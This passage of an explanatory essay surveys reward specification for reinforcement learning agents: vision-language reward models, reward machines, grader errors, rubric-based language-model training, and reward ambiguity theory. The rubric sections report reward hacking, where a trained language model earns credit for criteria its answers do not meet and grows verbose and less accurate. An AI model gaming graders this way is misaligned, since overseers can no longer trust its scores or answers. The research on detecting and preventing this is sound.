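Both are exact, and anyone who can read them can see what the agent will be rewarded for. The translation has to use one of them, but a discriminator can learn something in between, and its users may not notice.

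Such code needs the coordinates of the objects. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, describe a method that needs only images. A language model translates the task into a *reward machine*, a diagram of stages with a rule for moving from one to the next. For "pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box", it looks like this:

```
start --red box--> stage 1 --green box--> stage 2 --blue box--> done (+1)

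any other pickup --> failed
```

The rules consist of simple statements, such as "a red object was just picked up", and a VLM judges from the images when each one is true. The current stage records what has already happened, which the reward needs when a task's steps must happen in order.

The instruction does not prohibit picking up a ball between the boxes. The failure rule in the second line of the diagram comes from the prompt that Parac and colleagues wrote for this environment, which tells the language model to reject any pickup out of sequence because pickups cannot be undone. Their prompt for a grid world where the agent visits objects in order contains no such rule, so the same form of instruction is stricter in the first environment than in the second. A user who inspects the machine can see this line and delete it if they disagree with it.

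The questions to the VLM can also specify what vague words mean. Parac and colleagues ask whether the window is "fully open" and add that a partly open one does not count. For the drawer, they ask only whether it is open, which leaves the threshold to the VLM.

In a test of the translation, a language model produced 120 machines, ten for each of 12 tasks. Of these, 114 were equivalent to machines written by experts, and the other six were malformed. The tasks were worded precisely and the prompts contained detailed advice, so this is weak evidence of how well the model would handle the loose instructions people normally give.

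Parac and colleagues then trained policies on rewards from the machines and compared them with two ways of asking the VLM about the whole task:

| Task | Progress score | Verdict | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in order | 31% | 14% | 100% |
| Pick up red, green and blue boxes in order | 21% | 20% | 74% |
| Open the drawer and the window | 63% | 73% | 98% |
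| Put the cube in the drawer | 6% | 2% | 87% |
| Close the drawer and window, then lock both | 10% | 9% | 53% |

The policies in the last column used the expert-written machines, not the generated ones. The results therefore show the value of splitting a task into simple questions, assuming the translation is right.

A reward machine gives the same final reward for every way of completing the task, so discounting favours the quickest. Parac and colleagues also tested a version with a progress score Φ. At each step the agent receives an extra γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state), so it gains when progress rises and loses when progress falls. In theory, this leaves the best policy unchanged. CLIP's similarity score lacks this property when used directly as the reward, because the agent keeps collecting it while it stays in a high-scoring state.

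The VLM still makes mistakes, and the method reduces their effect by tracking how likely each stage is. Suppose the agent must reach a red object on a grid of 64 cells, six of which hold an object, and every object is a circle or a triangle. Suppose also that the VLM reports a true statement 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. If it reports "red" but neither "circle" nor "triangle", an empty cell with one false report is much more likely than a red object with an overlooked shape, and the probability that the agent is still at the start is 94%. If it reports both "red" and "circle", the probability that the agent has reached the red object is 84%.

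This helps only with statements that the VLM can usually judge. In 99.3% of images, it correctly judged whether the cube was in the drawer. The written rule for the window was clear, but the VLM judged "the window is fully open" correctly in only 59.0% of images, below the 63.9% it would have scored by always answering "no". Replacing the VLM's labels with correct ones raised success on the task of closing and locking from 53% to 97%.

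## What agents do when unintended outcomes are rewarded

Even a reward model that makes far fewer mistakes than the VLM in Parac and colleagues' window task can mislead an agent early in training, when successes are rare. Suppose an untrained agent completes a task in 1 episode out of 100, and the reward model rewards every success and 5% of the failures. About five of the six rewards then go to failures, so the next update mostly strengthens the wrong behaviour.

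An agent can be rewarded for an unintended outcome in two ways. In a grounding error, the sentence specifying the reward doesn't accurately describe the outcome. In *literal satisfaction*, the agent makes the sentence true but defeats the writer's purpose. The failure is literal satisfaction if a careful person who saw the sentence and the outcome, but didn't know what the writer intended, would call the sentence true.

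*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP's similarity score as a reward to train a robot arm to open a door. The gripper moved to where it would have been after opening the door, without touching the handle. This is a clear grounding error, because the door stayed shut, which doesn't match the task description on any reading. Fu and colleagues mainly blame the difference between CLIP's training images and the simulator's.

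### Scores that ignore "not" and "then"

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested similarity rewards in three simulated worlds. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game, Minigrid is a grid world where the agent must visit objects in a set order, and Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game with ladders, ropes and locked doors. The agent followed a list of instructions such as "climb down the middle ladder" and "jump to grab the key". The team trained CLIP further on expert recordings from each world, then used it to score how well the agent's behaviour matched the current instruction.

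Before training any agents, the researchers altered matching pairs of recordings and instructions so that the recording no longer fulfilled the text. They played recordings backwards, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the order of two joined recordings, or removed one of the two. The altered pairs still received high scores. A recording of an agent climbing a ladder could therefore score highly for an instruction not to climb it. For "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance", a score of this kind may reward the right actions in the wrong order. The problem persisted even though the further training had included similar altered pairs as examples of mismatches. These are grounding errors, because the instructions were clear.

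In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards across large areas of the rooms, even for falling off cliffs. They tended to repeat easy actions that earned high rewards, such as moving in one direction, and neglected actions that needed precise timing. The table compares agents trained with and without the similarity reward. The score combines an agent's success rates on the individual instructions, and its scale differs between worlds.

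| Rewards during training | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game's own | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Plus similarity, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Plus similarity, several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Plus a bonus for exploring | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

Adding the similarity reward lowered every score, though the differences in Montezuma's Revenge are small. In Crafter, about 98% of the rewards were correct when the team tested the reward models on recordings, yet agents with the similarity reward did much worse than those without it. Part of that loss came from the instructions, because a fixed list doesn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks. Minigrid is better evidence of damage from wrong rewards, but the reward models were also less accurate there, with only 70% to 73% of rewards correct.

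### Comparing false positives with false negatives

To separate the effect of wrong rewards from other problems, Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with programmed reward models that read the agent's position from Montezuma's Revenge. One version rewarded each instruction correctly and in order. A second added small rewards inside a circle around each target, and a third rewarded the instructions in any order. Values in the last column below are higher when an agent learns to reach the exit sooner.

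| Rewards during training, besides the game's own | Success rate | Area under the reward curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| Correct instruction rewards | 100% | 0.287 |
| Exploration bonus | 100% | 0.550 |
| Bonus and correct instruction rewards | 100% | 0.608 |
| Bonus and rewards near the targets | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Bonus and rewards in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

Some of the circles around the targets included places where the agent was falling to its death, so agents visited those dead ends more often. When order didn't matter, the agent kept going after the reward for the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without the key it needed to open the door. Carrying out every instruction would still have earned the highest total reward, but the agent got stuck before discovering that.

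The door case is a grounding error if the whole list counts as the description, because the list put the key first. If only "Walk left to the door" counts, the case is literal satisfaction, because the agent did walk left to the door.

Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only the exploration bonus as the extreme case of false negatives, because it received no instruction rewards. It always reached the exit, while the agents with false positives often failed, so the researchers conclude that false positives do more harm. But this result depends on the bonus. Without it, an agent with correct instruction rewards always succeeded and one with no instruction rewards never did, so missing rewards do little harm only if the agent has another way to find the goal.

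Another experiment compared missing rewards with extra ones. One reward model omitted x% of the correct rewards, and the other gave every correct reward plus a small extra one at x% of the locations on the map. The extra rewards lowered the final score more than the omissions did. However, a map has far more locations than the task has instructions, so the same x produces many more extra rewards than omitted ones.

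### The argument about overestimates

Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument based on a 2021 framework called heuristic-guided reinforcement learning. They treat the extra reward as an estimate, h(s), of the return still available from state s. If the only real reward is 1 at the goal, the true value under the best policy is V\*(s) = γᵏ when the goal is k steps away.

A false positive makes h(s) too high. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent receives credit for fetching a key it doesn't have. The credit sets h(s) to 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82, as if the exit were 20 steps away. The agent actually needs 60 steps because it must go back for the key, so the state is worth only 0.99^60 ≈ 0.55.

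Training on h changes the problem the agent is solving. The resulting loss, called the *bias*, has an upper bound proportional to the sum of two terms:

```
underestimates = average over the best policy's paths of
                 Σ (βγ)^(t−1) · [V*(s_t) − h(s_t)]

overestimates  = average over the agent's own paths of
                 Σ γ^(t−1) · [h(s_t) − W(s_t)]
```

W(s) is the best return available from s in the changed problem, and β sets how much influence h has, with none at β = 1. The best policy's paths stay the same whatever the agent learns, but the agent's own paths shift during training towards states where h is high. One overestimate can therefore lead the agent to others, so this term is hard to limit.

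The argument applies only when a definite set of states shows that the agent has fulfilled an instruction. This excludes instructions about a course of events unless the state records those events. The argument also leaves out the loss from imperfect learning on the changed problem, which it attributes to the learning algorithm. A larger upper bound on the loss doesn't prove that the loss is larger in any particular task.

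There is also a gap in how it treats false negatives. The proof that the overestimate term does no harm requires h to be *pessimistic*, which means that in every state

max over actions of [reward + γ · average h(next state)] ≥ h(s).

Huang and colleagues equate this condition with never overestimating, but a missed success can also break it. Suppose γ = 0.9 and h correctly assigns 0.81 to one state. The next state on the way to the goal is worth 0.9, but the reward model misses it and h assigns it 0. If no other move does better, the left side is 0.9 × 0 = 0, which is below 0.81, even though h overestimates nothing. The proof therefore covers only some of the reward models that err by missing successes.

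Their practical remedy accepts more false negatives to reduce false positives:

reward = max(B − p, 0)

B is 1 if the similarity passes a high threshold and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of steps at which that instruction passed in the previous round of training. If "climb the ladder" passed at 60% of steps in that round, its reward drops to 0.4. The agent can earn the reward for each instruction only once.

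With the reward model that receives only the latest frame, the correction raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 37.5 and the Montezuma's Revenge score from 0.142 to 0.162. The Crafter score fell from 9.4 to 8.0, because the formula penalises frequent successes and the agent must eat and drink repeatedly to survive in Crafter. Combined with the exploration bonus, the corrected reward scored 0.267 in Montezuma's Revenge, well above 0.174 for the bonus alone. In Minigrid, the combination scored 57.7 and the bonus alone 55.5, so the language reward added little once the agent could explore well.

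Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their long tasks with rare rewards may exaggerate the harm from false positives. Rewarding partly correct attempts can help an agent explore. This fits Bahdanau and colleagues' observation that learning was faster when AGILE made many early false positives.

### Rewriting an instruction to prevent false rewards

Agents can still be rewarded for unintended outcomes when newer VLMs judge directly whether a robot has finished. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, told a simulated robot arm to "pick up a nut and place it onto a peg". Qwen3-VL-8B, a VLM released in 2025, judged after every step whether the arm had done so. Over five training runs, the reward from the VLM rose, but the arm never completed the task.

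The VLM often gave the reward while the arm was still picking up the nut. In tests on recordings of successful demonstrations, it rewarded 5.3% of the unfinished states and only 0.6% of the finished ones. Rewarding the pickup is a grounding error because the nut is not yet on the peg.

Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM unchanged and rewrites its instruction before policy training begins:

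1. A person or a program provides three successful demonstrations in simulation, with a label at each moment for whether the task is complete.
2. The method cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at different moments.
3. The VLM judges the clips using the current instruction.
4. A second VLM receives the instruction, the error rates, a labelled demonstration and five misjudged clips, and writes a new instruction.
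5. The new instruction replaces the old one if it gets a higher score on the clips.

The method repeats this 100 times in each of ten separate runs and keeps the best instruction. The score is

score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted.

These are the results for four tasks:

| Task | Unfinished states rewarded, before → after | Finished states rewarded, before → after |
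|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put a round nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Put a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

With a weight of 0.01, removing one percentage point of false positives raises the score as much as going from recognising no successes to recognising all of them, which explains the emphasis on false positives. For the can, the score rose from 0.749 to 1.007. An instruction that made the VLM answer "no" every time would score 1.000, so the search can easily get stuck there, which is why the method uses several runs.

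Missing some successes to avoid rewarding failures makes sense when most attempts fail. Suppose the arm puts the can in its container in 10 of 100 episodes, and the error rates on the clips also apply at the end of an episode. With the generic instruction, the VLM rewards all 10 successes and about 23 of the 90 failures, so 30% of the rewards are correct. With the rewritten instruction, it rewards about seven successes and no failures, so the agent gets fewer rewards but all of them encourage the intended behaviour.

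In the policy experiments, the VLM gave a reward only at the end of each episode. On the can and the square nut, policies trained with the rewritten instructions succeeded more often than those trained with the generic ones, and the gap was clearer for the can. On four other simulated tasks, Demo2Reward raised success by up to 40% and outperformed all the VLM-based alternatives, including Lee and colleagues' RoboReward. Policies trained on the true reward peaked at about 60% to 80% success on these tasks, and Demo2Reward came close to that level on the task of pushing a mug under a coffee machine.

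Gumbsch and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to put a lid on a pot, using ten demonstrations to rewrite the instruction. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the generic instruction and about the same as with a hand-written success test. They repeated this experiment three times.

These policies also learned from demonstrations, which made missed successes less harmful. One of the two learning algorithms starts with a policy that copies them, and the other draws half of each training batch from them. An agent that had to find its first success by chance would learn much more slowly if the reward model recognised only 6.7% of successes, as it did with the square nut.

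### What the new instructions say

The original instruction was that the robot "must place the can into its corresponding container". The rewritten one requires the can to sit "fully and stably" in a compartment, with the arm still and the gripper no longer holding the can. These details help the VLM recognise an unfinished state, but they also make explicit that the robot must let go. The rewrite therefore addresses both a grounding error and the possibility that the robot could satisfy the original wording while still holding the can.

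The new instruction also drops the word "corresponding", so a can in the wrong compartment could satisfy it, although it would fail the old one. The measured rate of 0% doesn't rule this out, because all the unfinished clips come from demonstrations that later succeed, and none shows a robot completing the wrong task. The team also measured the rate on the same three demonstrations it had used to choose the wording.

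Other rewrites stray further from the task. The generic instruction for a box was to grasp the cover and close the box with it. One rewrite omits the cover and can be satisfied by a final image of the gripper holding the box off the table with a green dot visible on top. Another describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the VLM misidentified its color. Such instructions can work well as tests for one VLM and one set of scenes but describe the author's goal poorly.

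An arm that lifted the box without closing it might satisfy the version of the instruction with the green dot. But policies trained on that version succeeded about as often as those trained on two other rewrites. The demonstrations may have kept the policies close to the intended behaviour. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the rewritten instructions could fail if visual conditions change between the demonstrations and training.

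### Written criteria for language models

A language model that answers questions can be trained in a similar way, with another model grading its answers. The grader uses a *rubric*, a list of written criteria for each question, such as "lists at least three symptoms". Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the grader marks as met.

Many of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose four answers deserve 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so the average is 0.5. If the grader wrongly credits the worst answer with meeting a criterion worth 0.3, its score rises to 0.7 and the average to 0.575. Training now makes the worst answer more likely and the two that deserved 0.5 less likely.

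Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate grader mistakes from gaps in the rubric in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, using the weak grader GPT-4o-mini in one set of runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same criteria to the same answers.

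Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. The table gives the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| Grader during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak grader, nearly two-thirds of the weight the grader newly credited was for things the answers didn't do. The answers' score on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by doctors, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger grader, the score reached 0.316.

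Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these grounding errors in text into three types. In 36.0%, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 34.6%, it treated something missing from the answer as present, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The strong grader made about one-seventh as many errors as the weak one, with nearly the same proportions of each type.

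### Satisfying an incomplete rubric

The stronger grader left another problem unsolved. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model before and after training. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models judged the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the answers had changed:

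| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

In this case of literal satisfaction, the answers met more of the written criteria but got worse in ways the criteria hardly covered. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a safety warning, made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims rose.

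The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since the team didn't train another model on a better-balanced rubric. The judges without the rubric were still told to rate conciseness and pay special attention to factual errors. A user who wanted long answers might therefore disagree with some of their ratings, though the drop in factual correctness is harder to justify as a matter of preference.

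Adding up scores across criteria can also reward unintended outcomes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost points by meeting easier ones. Suppose the critical criterion is worth 5 points and five easy ones are worth 2 each. An answer that meets only the easy ones scores 10 out of 15, while one that meets the critical criterion and two easy ones scores 9. One alternative is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. But a grader has to enforce that rule, and the most common type of error Mahmoud and colleagues found was accepting answers that met only part of a combined requirement.

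### What more precise criteria change

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes vague wording from a missing criterion. A criterion is missing if a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also says Paris is in Asia loses no points. The wording is vague if a criterion asks for a definition of convergence without saying what a correct definition contains, so a wrong one can pass. When that happens, it is unclear whether the grader or the rubric is at fault.

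In a medical example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether this depends on the region. The answer notes that guidelines vary between regions but gives no frequency and doesn't ask where the patient lives. It arguably meets the criterion "considers the patient's location", which would make the failure one of literal satisfaction. It doesn't meet the criterion "asks for the patient's location", so a grader that gives credit for that makes a grounding error.

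Fan and Yoon measured how much graders depend on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to remove everything that met it, leaving the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the answers it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When they instead removed general statements and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. The required content made a difference of only 11 points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini.

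Their remedy gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so an answer with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 gets 0.1 on that criterion. Between stages of training, the method also rewrites unclear criteria, keeping only rewrites that bring the grader closer to reference judgements without changing what the criterion requires.

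With this method, accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than with an unchanged rubric and an ordinary grader. The gain can't be attributed to the clearer wording alone, because Fan and Yoon also changed the weights, added questions with altered facts, and rewarded answers from which a separate model could recover key information.

RubricArmor is a better test of the criteria themselves because the grader stays the same. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. Another model revises the rubric so that this answer loses credit, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria remain. These steps repeat for up to seven rounds before the language model starts training.

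Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. On average across nine test sets, rubrics written directly from the question favoured the better answer 70.1% of the time, and the repaired rubrics did so 77.1%. The figure was 72.8% when the method wrote sample answers without trying to exploit the rubric, so most of the gain came from looking for answers that met the wording of the criteria but not their intent.

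The researchers then trained three language models on the repaired rubrics and on rubrics from competing methods. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The repairs both add missing criteria and clarify vague ones, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. But it shows that changing a reward's text can improve what a model learns even when the grader is no better at applying it.

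## When ambiguity in a reward does no harm

Ambiguity in a reward needs fixing only if it can change what the agent does in a way that matters. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to check this.

*Partial identifiability* means that several reward functions fit the available data equally well, even with unlimited data. This ambiguity does no harm if the differences between those functions don't affect what the reward is used for. The *ambiguity tolerance* of a use is how far reward functions may differ without changing its result.

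### Sources and uses

Skalse and colleagues describe the data and the intended use as functions of the reward function. A data source f turns the true reward function R\* into data f(R\*), such as a ranking of outcomes. With unlimited data, a learning algorithm finds a reward function R′ that produces the same data (f(R′) = f(R\*)). A use g turns a reward function into the result somebody needs, such as the best policy. R′ is good enough for that use if g(R′) = g(R\*).

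Suppose an agent can end an episode with a red L in the corner, a red L in the middle or a straight red row, all the same number of steps away. Here are four possible reward functions:

| Reward function | L in the corner | L in the middle | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R₂ | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| R₃ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| R₄ | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each source or use divides them into groups that it cannot tell apart:

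| Source or use | Groups |
|---|---|
| Source: full ranking of the outcomes | {R₁, R₂}, {R₃}, {R₄} |
| Source: the worst outcome | {R₁, R₂, R₃}, {R₄} |
| Use: choosing the best outcome | {R₁, R₂}, {R₃, R₄} |

Rewards that give the same full ranking of outcomes also give the same best outcomes, so knowing the ranking is enough to choose the best outcome. If the true reward is R₁ and the algorithm learns R₂, the two Ls are still tied for best.

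Knowing only the worst outcome isn't enough, because R₁ and R₃ then fall in the same group. If the true reward is R₃ but the algorithm learns R₁, the agent may build the L in the middle, which is worth half as much as the one in the corner.

The general definition is

f ≤ g if, for all R₁ and R₂, f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Skalse and colleagues read this as "f is no more ambiguous than g". When g is a use of the reward, the relation means that g tolerates the ambiguity of f. The relation can also compare two sources. For example, the full ranking is no more ambiguous than the worst outcome, because the ranking shows which outcome is worst.

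A ranking of outcomes can be too ambiguous to determine the best action when actions have random results. Suppose two reward functions rank the corner L first, the middle L second and the row last, but the first assigns them values of 3, 2 and 0 and the second assigns 10, 2 and 0. The agent can build the middle L for certain or attempt the corner L, which turns into a row half the time. The attempt is worth 1.5 on average under the first reward function and 5 under the second, so building the middle L is better under the first and attempting the corner L is better under the second.

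Comparisons by a judge who makes mistakes can carry more information than error-free comparisons. In a common model of such mistakes, the judge prefers the better of two episodes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in return. The judge prefers the corner L to the middle L 73% of the time if their returns are 3 and 2, and 99.97% if they are 10 and 2, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues caution that this inference depends heavily on the exact model of the mistakes and on unlimited data.

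### Changes that leave the best policy the same

Some changes to a reward function never affect which policy is best. Doubling every reward is one example. Another is *potential shaping*, which Parac and colleagues used to add progress scores to their reward machines. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for a move from s to s′ to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

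States that end the episode have a potential of 0.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can go from the start to a halfway state and then to the finish, where it earns a reward of 1. The start has a potential of 0.2 and the halfway state 0.5:

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to halfway | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 |
| Halfway to finish | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Return | 0.9 | 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.7 |

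The return falls by 0.2, the potential of the start state. The halfway state's potential cancels out because the agent gains 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 when it enters that state and loses 0.5 one step later, which is also 0.45 after discounting. The return of every other policy from this start also falls by 0.2, so their ranking does not change.

An ordinary bonus of 0.5 for each visit to the halfway state would not cancel out. An agent that goes straight to the finish would get a return of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. One that moves back and forth forever between the start and the halfway state would get 0.5/(1 − 0.81) = 2.63, so the best policy would never finish. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that, without discounting, the extra rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero.

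Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, as does multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Any other change may make a worse policy look best, unless more is known about the environment.

When the environment is known, many more changes are safe. Skalse and colleagues call them *optimality-preserving transformations*. Such a change from R₁ to R₂ requires a function Ψ that gives each state a new value, with

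average over s′ of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action a in every state s. The two sides must be equal for the actions that are best under R₁, and only for those.

To see how much freedom this leaves, suppose the agent in the example can also quit at the start, which ends the episode with no reward, or go back from the halfway state. Set Ψ to 10 at the start, 4 at the halfway state and 0 at the end of the episode. The new rewards must then be:

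- exactly 10 − 0.9 × 4 = 6.4 for going from the start to the halfway state;
- exactly 4 for finishing;
- anything below 10 for quitting;
- anything below 4 − 0.9 × 10 = −5 for going back.

The best policy would be the same whether quitting earned 9.9 or −1,000. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same set of optimal policies exactly when an optimality-preserving transformation turns one into the other. Ambiguity between such reward functions does no harm to anyone who wants an optimal policy. A learner observing a flawless expert who sometimes takes each of the best actions can also identify the reward only up to such a transformation.

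This tolerance is less reassuring if training stops before the agent has found the best policy. An agent that still quits in one episode out of ten loses little if quitting earns 9.9, but a great deal if it earns −1,000. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that preserving the order of all policies may be prudent. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that optimal policies do not generally determine that order, except in an environment with one state and two actions.

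An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than a flawless one. In two standard models, such an expert chooses actions at random but favours those with higher expected returns. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if the reward depends only on the state and the action, even unlimited data on this behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping. Potential shaping preserves the order of all policies, so the remaining ambiguity does no harm in the same environment.

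### A sentence as a data source

Skalse and colleagues analyse demonstrations, comparisons and numerical returns, but not text. Their theorems about specific data sources therefore do not cover text, and applying their framework to it is an illustration.

The author's choice of words can serve as the data source. Three people might all write "build an L-like shape from red blocks" when one accepts any red L, another wants it in the corner and a third wants the blue blocks left alone. A reward model given only the sentence cannot tell which of the three is meant. Their reward functions have different best policies, so the strict condition f ≤ g fails.

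Ambiguity in a sentence that specifies a reward is harmless if, for every reward function compatible with the sentence, every optimal policy ends in a state the person intended. For example, a person who asks for an L shape and would accept one anywhere has no reason to object if the agent builds it in the corner.

How demanding this condition is depends on which reward functions count as compatible. Suppose a compatible function only has to give every matching state a positive reward, of any size, and other states nothing. Then one compatible function gives 100 to a particular L and 0.01 to every other L, which makes that L the best target even if it is several steps further away. Another function could favor any other L in the same way, so the author would have to accept every matching state that the agent can reach.

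If a compatible reward function must also give all matching states the same reward, then apart from its size, the reward depends only on whether a state matches. The best policy goes to the nearest matching state, so the person who wrote the description only has to accept the matching states nearest to where the agent will start. A reward model with a yes-or-no output fits this case better than one based on CLIP's similarity score, which varies among matching states.

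Skalse and Abate show that ruling out reward functions can reduce ambiguity and never increases it. This helps only if the true reward function is not ruled out and the algorithm chooses from those that remain. If the writer leaves a condition out of the text, the first requirement fails, because the writer does not value all states that match the text equally. The nearest matching state may still be acceptable, but the assumption of equal rewards no longer guarantees it.

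A learning algorithm can also be wrong about how the data arose. Skalse and Abate prove that an algorithm based on one standard model of an imperfect expert still finds the right optimal policies for a broad class of experts. These experts must take every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. An algorithm that assumes a flawless expert does not tolerate such errors. An algorithm that learns from text makes a similar mistake if it assumes authors write down everything they want, because some, like the one with the unstated condition, do not.

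### One bad outcome among a hundred

The share of matching states that an instruction's author would reject doesn't determine whether the instruction's ambiguity is harmful.

Suppose an agent can reach 100 end states that match an instruction. The instruction's author would accept 99 of them, each ten steps away, but the remaining state is bad and only six steps away. The agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching any of these states, which ends the episode. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an acceptable state gives a return of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, and the bad state gives 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.941. The policy that maximizes return therefore always ends in the bad state, although only 1% of the matching states are bad.

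Changing the distances or the numbers of states gives different results:

| Acceptable states | Bad states | Where the best policy ends |
|---|---|---|
| 99, ten steps away | 1, six steps away | Always in the bad state |
| 99, six steps away | 1, ten steps away | Always in an acceptable state |
| 1, six steps away | 99, ten steps away | Always in the acceptable state |
| 99, ten steps away | 1, ten steps away | In any of them, since all returns are equal |

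Swapping the distances, as in the second row, makes the ambiguity harmless. It stays harmless in the third row, even though 99% of the matching states are bad. The condition fails in the last row because some best policies end in the bad state, although an agent that chose among the 100 states at random would end there only 1% of the time.

A small difference in reward can outweigh the distance, as with CLIP's similarity scores. In the first row, an acceptable state becomes the better target once its reward exceeds 1/0.99⁴ ≈ 1.041, about 4% more than the bad state's. With γ = 0.9, its reward would need to be about 52% higher.

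How often the agent fails also depends on where it starts. If the bad state is the nearest matching state from 30% of the starting positions, and the agent starts from each position equally often, the best policy fails in 30% of episodes.

An agent that has not finished training may also behave better than the policy that maximizes the reward. It might find one of the 99 acceptable states first and keep returning there until it explores further and finds the shorter route to the bad one. A low failure rate partway through training is therefore weak evidence that the ambiguity is harmless.

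The original grid with four red and four blue blocks resembles the third row. Only 56 of its 574,560 matching arrangements (less than 0.01%) leave the blue blocks in place. But moving a blue block takes at least two extra actions, one to pick it up and one to drop it, so the quickest way to build an L will often leave the blue blocks alone, even though the instruction doesn't mention them. The exception is a blue block that is in the way, since moving it can save more steps than it adds.

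Discounting tends to discourage an agent from breaking unstated conditions when doing so takes effort, but it tends to encourage violations when meeting the conditions takes effort. For example, an agent carrying soup has a reason to hurry if spilling doesn't reduce its reward.

### Combining sources

When one source is too ambiguous, a second can help if it separates reward functions that the first groups together. In the example with four reward functions, suppose one source reveals only the worst outcome and another reveals only the best:

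| Source | Groups |
|---|---|
| Worst outcome | {R₁, R₂, R₃}, {R₄} |
| Best outcome or outcomes | {R₁, R₂}, {R₃, R₄} |
| Both | {R₁, R₂}, {R₃}, {R₄} |

The two sources can't be ranked by how informative they are, because each separates a pair of rewards that the other doesn't. The worst outcome separates R₃ from R₄, and the best outcome separates R₁ from R₃. Using both sources still leaves R₁ and R₂ in one group, but this does no harm to someone who only wants the best outcome.

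Skalse and colleagues prove that if neither f ≤ g nor g ≤ f, combining data sources f and g leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either one alone. Each source separates at least one pair of reward functions that the other cannot, and the combined data keep both distinctions.

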